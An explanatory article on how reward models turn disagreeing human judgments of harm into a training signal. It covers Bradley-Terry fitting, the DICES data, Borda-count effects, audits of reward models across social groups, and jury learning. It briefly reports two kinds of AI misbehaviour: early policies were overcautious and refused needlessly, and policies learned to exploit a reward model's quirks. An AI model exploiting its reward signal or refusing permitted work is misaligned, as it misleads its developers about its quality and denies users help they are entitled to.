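# Group-conditioned and distributional reward models for harmlessness

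## Background: how human judgments of harm become a training signal

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments. People read a model's responses and judge which are more helpful or less harmful, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from those judgments to score new responses. A reward model usually returns one number per response, but people disagree about harm, and a single number can't represent that disagreement. A group-conditioned reward model takes a group of people as an input and predicts the score that group would give. A distributional reward model returns a spread of scores instead of one. Both modify a training method that researchers have applied to language models since about 2019.

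### The training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgments into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

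Raters are the people who judge or compare the responses. The policy is the language model being trained; in reinforcement learning, the term means whatever picks the actions. RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action and scores it once, at the end. The next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the policy wrote, whereas in a video game a policy takes thousands of actions and each one changes what happens next.

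OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The signal for questions that a program can't check, such as whether a joke is cruel, still has to come from someone's judgment.

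### From a choice to a score

A rater typically sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A as a function of the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of −7 and −8 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not show that a response is safe.

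The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, that loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 100 raters judge this pair and 73 pick A, the total loss is lowest when the difference in scores is almost exactly 1. Fitting thus turns the split in votes into a gap between scores, which makes it in effect an implicit voting rule. The formula contains no information about who the 27 raters who picked B were.

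### Training against the score

Most developers who train a policy against a reward model have used proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a related algorithm. PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Within one update, it stops rewarding further change once a response's probability has moved by a set amount.

Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the starting model's. The penalty's effect varies a good deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) multiplied the divergence by 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below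 100, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The derivation Lambert presents starts from the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the score with a ratio of probabilities, so standard DPO treats disagreement among raters the same way a Bradley-Terry reward model does.

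Best-of-n selection is simpler still. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Because this doesn't change the policy, it is a convenient way to see which responses a reward model scores highly before doing a full training run.

All of these methods train the policy to produce whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The policy had learned to exploit that model's quirks. If a reward model wrongly predicts what some raters find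 harmful, the policy can learn to exploit that error too.

### Where harmlessness data differ

Those comparisons come from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a chat assistant. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", and Bai and colleagues gathered the two halves separately. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, raters tried to get the model to use toxic language or assist with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* response at each turn. The conversation then continued from that response. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness ones.

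Asking raters to pick the worse response let them explore how badly the model could behave, but the resulting data had many examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a good reply to someone several turns into a harmful request. A flat refusal scores very well on such data and is easy to learn, so early policies became overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have raters pick the better response.

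Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in the reward model. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, but reward models trained on a mixture could learn both. "Harmless" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning in this dataset, which is whatever raters had in mind when asked which of two responses did more harm. The other half of the data covers helpfulness.

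The researchers did not define harm. They let raters use their own intuitions, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of filtering. Variety was limited, though, because early on roughly 20 US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, produced about 80% of the data. The team chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote, without checking whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's. When the researchers later judged some 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak evidence about how much people disagree over harm in particular, because the figure combines helpfulness with harmlessness, doesn't separate carelessness from real differences of opinion, and comes from a sample the team suspected was unrepresentative. The HH-RLHF dataset can't provide much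 better evidence, because the person who held the conversation made the choice and nobody else routinely judged the same pair.

Anthropic next replaced human raters with an AI system for harmlessness feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes starting from an assistant trained only on human judgments of helpfulness and using human harmlessness comparisons only for reference. This saves people from reading a lot of unpleasant text, but it does not settle whose standard of harm the AI feedback should follow.

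### Comparisons and ratings

HH-RLHF consists of pairwise comparisons, which Lambert describes as the common practice. The alternative is an absolute rating, where a rater scores a single response, for example from 1 to 5, or labels it safe or unsafe.

Comparisons depend less than scores on how strict each rater is. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the same response a 2 and a 4 but still agree on which of two responses is worse. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. If both explain how to poison a neighbor, one is still marked as preferred, and the reward model learns only that it was the less bad of the two. Comparisons also tend to lose information about how strongly raters preferred a response. The HH-RLHF interface let raters mark the strength of their preference, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

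A rating records whether a rater thinks a response crosses a line, which is often what matters when judging harm. But raters put the line in different places, and a single rating doesn't show whether the rater saw more harm or just marks severely. Developers can convert ratings into comparisons by pairing a highly rated response with a lower-rated one to the same prompt. They can't convert comparisons into ratings, because a comparison doesn't record whether either response crosses the line.

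### DICES: many raters on the same conversation

Studying disagreement requires data in which many people judge the same thing and the record shows who they were. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents such data, collected at Google. People tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe in conversations of at most five turns, and raters then judged the chatbot's last response. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict was that the response was unsafe.

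The dataset has two parts, with more than 2.5 million answers between them:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Most rating projects use three to five people per item. In DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation, and the team recruited for balance across gender, age, and race or ethnicity. After the team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same answer, 36,400 overall verdicts remained. Just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

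Averages can hide differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the response unsafe. Across all 104 raters, 61 said unsafe, 35 said safe and 8 were unsure.

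The gap is large and has an obvious explanation in American history, but it rests on few people, 9 of 25 White raters against 16 of 23 Black raters. It would close if four people in each group changed their minds. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration. They then analyzed both parts of DICES together, using a statistical model that separates the effects of group membership from those of raters' individual habits and the content of each conversation. Verdicts did not clearly differ by race or gender alone, but they did differ by combinations of the two. For example, the researchers estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to call one something other than safe.

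In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) present a general test of whether a group of raters has a shared view of its own. They divide the agreement among the group's members by the agreement between members and everyone else. Agreement of 0.30 within the group and 0.25 with others, for example, gives a ratio of 1.2, and anything above 1 suggests a shared view. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often a random group has a ratio at least as high. On DICES-350 and a set of social media posts, they found that some groups differ reliably from other raters, depending on the task.

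Besides demographics, the verdict depends on whether experts or crowd raters give it. In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of those cases, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. The choice between expert and crowd labels therefore reverses the training signal on about a third of these conversations.

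DICES also has limits as training data. It contains 1,340 conversations, far fewer than the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. Raters judged only one response in each conversation, so the dataset lacks the pairs of responses to the same prompt that the Bradley-Terry formula requires. It is better suited to testing whether a model can predict which raters will object to a given response.

A model can make that prediction in two ways. The first is to condition on who judges. Given the lynching conversation and the input "Black raters", the model should put the chance of an "unsafe" verdict near 70%, and for "White raters" near 36%. The developer then has to decide which groups to ask about and how much each should count, as in jury learning. The second is to predict the distribution of judgments. Given the same conversation and no group, the model should return something close to 61 unsafe,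 35 safe and 8 unsure out of 104. The first method requires a record of who the raters were, or at least some examples of their other judgments. The second can work from the judgments alone, but then the developer cannot tell whether the people objecting are the ones the remark was about.

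## What a single reward score does with disagreement

With only two responses to compare, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the majority's choice higher. With three or more, one set of scores has to fit several split votes at once, and often no set fits them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which response scores highest in that case.

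### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of response a when the hidden context is z. If z stands for the rater, u(a, z) is how good that rater finds a, and the rater picks a over b whenever u(a, z) > u(b, z). The training data show only p(a, b), the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins across all raters.

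The unrecorded variable z can be the rater's identity or the question the rater had in mind. Once a developer pools the two halves of HH-RLHF, for example, the record of a comparison doesn't show whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm. z can also be the rater's random error. Under this broad definition, a 60–40 split looks the same whether it comes from two groups with firm views or from one group of careless raters.

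Context is no longer hidden if a model can infer it from the input. Reward models trained on the pooled HH-RLHF data could infer from the prompt whether the helpfulness or harmlessness standard applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior. Prompts seldom reveal as much about who the rater was.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses.

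The proof starts from the point where the training loss is lowest. There, a small change in any one response's score no longer improves the fit. Working out the derivative gives one equation for each response a, where r_a is its score and the sums run over all the other responses c:

sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_c)) = sum of p(a, c)

The left side adds up the win rates that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side adds up a's actual win rates. Adding one half to both sides, for a's tie with itself, makes the left side an increasing function of r_a that is the same for every response. A response with a higher total actual win rate must therefore have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a small penalty on large scores, which adds another increasing term, so the argument still holds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the result without the penalty.

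So the fit gets each response's total right, but it can get individual pairs badly wrong.

### A joke with and without a slur

Suppose a user asks for a joke, and raters compare three responses. A is a joke with a slur, B is the same joke without the slur, and C is a refusal. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
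|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, joke with slur | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B, joke without slur | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C, refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest score. If C's score is 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. These scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but raters chose B only 40% of the time. They also predict that B beats C 82% of the time, but raters always chose B. The first prediction is 18 points too high and the second is 18 points too low, so the errors cancel.

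If C is removed and raters compare only A and B, the joke with the slur (A) wins 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher. No rater has changed their mind, so the learned standard of harm depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

Which response scores higher also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines Borda count relative to the distribution of responses used for comparisons, so the tipping point can be calculated. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, and A and B are equally common, B scores higher when refusals make up more than a fifth of the draws, and A scores higher when they make up less. The draws usually come from a policy, so the ranking can change when the policy does. An overcautious policy, like the early ones of Bai and colleagues, would produce many refusals,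 so the reward model would mark down the slur. If developers then fixed the overcaution and collected new comparisons from the same raters, the slur could score higher.

Whether B *should* win is a separate question. A beats each of the other responses head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such an option among Borda count's known defects. Developers could use other voting rules, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to respect pairwise majorities. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that Borda count tends to favor compromises that no group strongly objects to. B is one such compromise, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank the slur last. That tendency seems like an advantage when judging harm.

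But the 40% get this protection only by luck. If the refusal were replaced with D, a weaker joke containing the same slur, the 60% might rank the responses A, D, B and the 40% might rank them B, A, D. The averages would then be 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for D, so A, which contains the slur, would score highest by a wide margin.

The theorem is also an idealization that assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and lets each response have any score. A real reward model is a neural network that generalizes from one prompt to another, and a typical HH-RLHF prompt comes with a single pair of responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on artificial data, where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upward, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The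 average value therefore keeps rising past 0.8, while the Borda count drops by about half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count. This confirms the theorem in a setting designed to suit it, but is weaker evidence about chatbots.

### What comparisons leave out

Expected utility, an alternative to Borda count, averages how good each rater finds a response, so it gives more weight to people who care more. Borda count replaces each rater's strength of feeling with a rank, the share of responses the rater likes less, and averages the ranks.

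Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10 points, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points. But the mention loses the vote 80 to 20, so a reward model trained on that vote penalizes it. The researchers acknowledge that using expected utility has its own danger, because the people with the most extreme preferences can determine the result.

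The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response. Theorem 3.2 in their paper requires each response's deviations from its average value to be independent of other responses' deviations and to follow the same distribution. Small differences between the deviations must also be possible. Raters' random slips fit these conditions fairly well, but disagreement about harm mostly doesn't, because raters differ far more over a remark about lynching than over a recipe, and someone who objects to one slur will probably object to the next.

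A reward model can rank responses differently from expected utility even when the majority agrees with expected utility on every pair. In one of the paper's examples, the first response gives 60% of raters a utility of 10 and the rest 0, the second gives 90% a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in all three pairings. But the reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts, which are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so it puts the second response first.

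No algorithm can fix this in general using only comparisons (Theorem 3.4). The proof needs just two responses, a and b. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, so b is better on average. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse on average. Comparisons split 50–50 in both populations. An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore rank the responses the same way in both, however much data it gets, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

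The joke example has the same problem. Suppose everyone values B at 2 and C at 0, and the 60% value A at 5. If the other 40% find the slur merely tasteless and value A at −1, A's average is 2.6, the highest of the three. If they find it threatening and value A at −10, A's average is −1, the lowest. Raters would give the same comparisons in both cases. Asking them how strongly they feel would help only to the extent that "much worse" means the same thing to different people.

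Pooled comparisons can also hide what kinds of raters there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons. For instance, if half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. The compromise that nobody ranks last is Y in the first case and X in the second, but the pooled data are the same in both. A developer who records which rater made each comparison can often reconstruct the rankings. Without such records, one option is to train a reward model that returns a spread of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose.

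### An incentive to misreport

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the voting literature for this without working through a case, but the joke example shows how it can happen. The 60% want A to win, but their honest answers put B on top. They already choose A every time, so they can only help it by lowering B's score. To do this, they pick the refusal, C, over B, even though they prefer B. If the whole group does this, B's average falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6, though just over a third of the group would be enough for A to win.

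The 40% can retaliate by also picking C over B, since B, their true favorite, can no longer win. C then wins every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, for an average of 0.7, which beats A's 0.6. The reward model therefore scores C, the refusal, highest, even though nobody ranks it first and the majority ranks it last.

This takes some coordination and a fair idea of how other people will answer. Paid raters have little reason to do it. A company that learns from its users' feedback is more exposed to it, since an organized group of users might care a great deal about what a chatbot will say. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that contributors can influence the outcome through the comparisons they supply as well as the answers they give. The few people who produced most of the early HH-RLHF data had both kinds of influence, because they also chose what to ask the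 model.

### Whose opinions do existing reward models match?

The theory doesn't show whose judgments are closest to the scores of the reward models developers use. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open-source reward models against the opinions of different social groups. One source of opinions was OpinionQA, which has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question separately, then converted the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. With two answers, softmax is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula, so scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%. If a group split 50–50 on that question, the reward model would be 23 points off, and its alignment with the group would be 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match.

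Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Elle also used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses. Overall alignment with PRISM raters ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. The order of the groups by alignment varied less across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA, where 1 means an identical order. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and age groups (0.80), much lower for ethnic groups (0.30), and close to zero for citizens versus non-citizens (0.05).

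Part of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives nearly equal percentages to every answer, which most closely matches groups whose members disagree most. That could also explain why people with more extreme political views ranked badly. Elle reports the same test statistic, 295.7, for differences between groups on both datasets, which is probably a mistake in one of the two. Opinions about science or politics are also not judgments of harm.

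BBQ, a dataset that tests for stereotypes, includes a question in which a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing. The possible answers to who planted the bomb are the Muslim, the Christian and "unknown". In the short version of the story, nothing points to either man. The reward model Beaver never scored an "unknown" answer highest on any question in the dataset, whereas Pythia-1B strongly favored such answers.

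Elle then tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt. The description was a short self-portrait ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but small, at 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06, and most reward models matched the target group better without a description. Steering also made two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

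This is not very surprising, because ordinary preference data rarely describe the rater, so a reward model has had little chance to learn how such a description should change a score. Elle ran the tests in 2024 on reward models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't turn an ordinary reward model into a group-conditioned one just by naming a group in the prompt.

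### How often do they agree with each group?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured agreement more directly. PRISM raters had scored several responses to each of their own prompts. The researchers split these scores into pairs of responses and counted how often a reward model ranked a pair the same way as the rater did. They tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each of nine attributes, they calculated the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. Six of the attributes appear below, with the number of people in the smallest group compared:

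| Attribute | Gap across the nine reward models (percentage points) | People in smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 43 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 95 |

The largest gaps occur where the smallest groups are tiny. Each gap compares only the best and worst groups, and a group of three Sikh raters can easily land at either extreme by chance, so the figure for religion is not very reliable. The figures for location are more reliable, because every region had at least 43 raters and the differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models. But the test treats all comparisons as independent, although each person supplied many, so the results look more certain than they are.

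The gap also depends on which responses people compared. In the joke example, a reward model that ranks the responses B, A, C matches each group's preferences on two of the three pairs, so the gap is zero. Without the refusal, the model matches only the 60% group's preference on the one remaining pair, so the gap is 100 points.

In another test, the researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the reward models' scores. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, Muslim ones −7.1 and Buddhist ones −7.2. These differences may be due as much to how the language models portray each group as to the reward models.

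Other audits have found gaps. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, found significant differences between groups in every reward model they tested, though the best-performing models had smaller ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varied the person mentioned in the prompt and kept the response fixed. The same response scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher when it mentioned a male rather than a female person in 74%.

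These percentages probably overstate the effect on a policy. If every response to a prompt gets the same bonus, the same response still scores highest. The average bonus for white prompts was 0.24 points, but most of it went to all responses equally. Only the extra amount a response gained under the prompt it was written for can change which one scores highest, and that was about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

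Li and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models, with a method they call FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). It starts from pairs of answers to the same question, written from the viewpoints of different groups, that the reward model scores very differently. Further training then minimizes

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

averaged over the pairs. The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the reward model close to the original. The weight λ matters a lot. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 a reward model could reach a perfect result by giving every response the same score.

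Applying FaRM to two small reward models reduced the gap in agreement, averaged over the nine attributes, from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Some of this narrowing came from slightly lower agreement with groups that the reward model had matched well. The second model's accuracy on a standard benchmark also fell, from 92.7% to 87.5% on safety and from 84.9% to 73.9% on difficult chat questions, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. They tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data, which makes the method look better than it is.

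*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints into the training of the reward model itself, with a proof that the fairness carries over to the policy. But both methods still give each response a single score, so a developer cannot specify that the targets of a slur should decide how harmful it is.

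## Jury learning: choosing whose judgments decide

A developer who wants the targets of a slur to have more say over how harmful it is must state how much say each group gets. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this for classifiers that flag toxic comments. The developer sets the jury composition, which is the share of seats each group receives on an imaginary jury, such as six seats for women and six for men. A model then predicts how each juror would rate a comment, and the combined ratings determine whether the classifier flags it. The developer can change the jury composition without collecting new data.

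### A prediction for every rater

The data came from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They paid 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and most people rated 20. Raters also gave their gender, race, age, education and politics, among other things. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. Ordinary online conversation would probably divide people less, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately took about half the comments from the range of an existing classifier's scores where raters in a pilot study had agreed least.

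These ratings cover only about 1 in 3,500 of the possible rater-comment pairs, and jury learning has to predict the rest. Gordon and colleagues compare this to a streaming service predicting which films a subscriber will like. But the service usually has other subscribers' ratings of a film, whereas a moderation system has to predict ratings for comments that nobody has rated. The researchers therefore combined a language model, which processes the comment, with a recommender network, which models the raters.

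The network uses three kinds of embedding, which are learned lists of numbers, to represent the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater. The content embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, and places a new comment near similar ones in the training data. Group embeddings represent attributes such as "woman" or "conservative". The network learns them from everyone who shares the attribute, which helps when a person has rated only 20 comments. The rater embedding captures how one person differs from their groups. The network multiplies features from all three together, so it can learn, for instance, that a comment's subject matters more to some raters than to others. It outputs a single predicted rating, and training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

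Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments. They compared it with a BERTweet classifier trained on aggregate labels, which makes the same prediction for every rater. The figures below are average errors in points on the 0–4 scale:

| Raters | Aggregate model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
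| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Jurors chosen by moderators | 1.05 | 0.62 |

The aggregate model did worst on Black raters, and jury learning almost removed that gap. The last row covers the juries that human moderators put together in a later experiment. An error of 0.62 is still large when the cutoff for "toxic" is 1, but averaging over jurors cancels much of it. On comments rated by ten people, the jury learning model's average prediction was off from their actual average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the aggregate model.

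Later results are mixed. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* and compared it with other methods on five datasets, including DICES-350. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of the raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the others. This may partly explain the poor result, because a rater embedding can't help with a person the model has never seen. The problem matters less for a jury, whose members all come from the training data.

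Modeling raters separately doesn't guarantee better predictions on disputed cases, though. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. A model trained on majority labels was 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. The drop was 28 points for a model with a separate output for each rater.

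### Filling twelve seats

To reach a verdict, the system fills each seat with a random rater who fits the seat's description, then averages the jurors' predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages. If the median is at least 1, the comment counts as toxic. Using the median limits the influence of an unusual jury or a few badly predicted raters, but it can't correct an error that affects most raters. The developer also sees what share of the juries called the comment toxic. If 85% did, the verdict depended little on which raters filled the seats.

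Suppose a comment insults a group, and 80% of the raters in that group would call it toxic, compared with 30% of other raters. If the targeted group has two of the twelve seats, the expected share of jurors who call the comment toxic is

(2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 12 = 4.6 / 12 ≈ 38%

With six seats, it is

(6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3) / 12 = 6.6 / 12 = 55%

If jurors vote and seven votes are enough to flag the comment, the chance that a randomly drawn jury flags it rises from 11% to 53%, a larger change than in the average. Moving three seats is enough to bring the expected share above one half, which first happens at five seats. Gordon and colleagues automated this kind of search with a system that looks for a "counterfactual jury", the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict.

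The jury learning toxicity classifier averages jurors' ratings instead of counting votes, so how strongly jurors feel also affects the verdict. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1, which is enough for the classifier to flag the comment even though three quarters of the jury saw nothing toxic in it. The verdict therefore depends on the aggregation rule the developer picks as well as on the jury's composition.

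A simpler system could assign every juror the majority view of their group. In the example, jurors from the targeted group would always vote "toxic" and everyone else never would. The toxic share would be 17% with two seats for the targeted group and 50% with six, instead of 38% and 55%. The system would ignore the fifth of the targeted group who don't find the comment toxic and the three in ten other raters who do. Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals to avoid this mistake, a form of the ecological fallacy, which is the assumption that what is true of a group is true of each member. Their interface also shows where each juror falls within the range of opinion in their group.

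Modeling individuals is also more accurate. When the researchers removed the rater embeddings and kept the group embeddings, the average error was 0.81. Knowing raters' groups thus accounts for only about 30% of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61, an early sign that group membership predicts judgments weakly.

### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 people who moderate online communities, mostly on Discord, to compose a jury for a hypothetical platform. The moderators saw sample comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and politics. Two of them used "other" to mean "anyone", so the analysis of the juries covers the remaining 16.

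In the original data, 74% of raters were White. The moderators gave non-White jurors about nine of the twelve seats, 2.9 times their share of the data, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten said they favored the groups that the sample comments targeted.

On average, these juries changed 14% of the aggregate model's classifications. As one would hope, most of the changes were on contested comments. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose classification changed and 37% of the time on the rest.

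But the moderators' choices probably don't account for the whole 14%. The comparison changes the model as well as the jury's composition, so a jury that mirrored the dataset would presumably have changed some classifications too. The figure could also be quite different on a real platform, where fewer comments are contested and "slightly toxic" might not be enough to flag one. And a changed classification isn't necessarily a better one, since there is no independent standard to check it against.

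### Seats that depend on the topic

A forum may need different juries for different comments. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator reserves eight of twelve seats for parents but might want more women when a comment could be misogynistic. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury. In their example, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm".

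Hashtags are a crude guide because many insults don't include one. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts which group a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much raters would disagree. The model removes the need to write a rule for every topic, but if it misidentifies the target, it predicts the ratings of the wrong group.

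It can also be unclear who the relevant people are. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding religious jurors when a comment is about religion. If the comment criticizes a church's teaching on divorce, that rule would give extra seats to people who may share the teaching, but not to divorced people who have suffered from it. A remark about a group's beliefs isn't necessarily an attack on its members, and the two are hard to distinguish by topic alone.

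### Who may set the composition?

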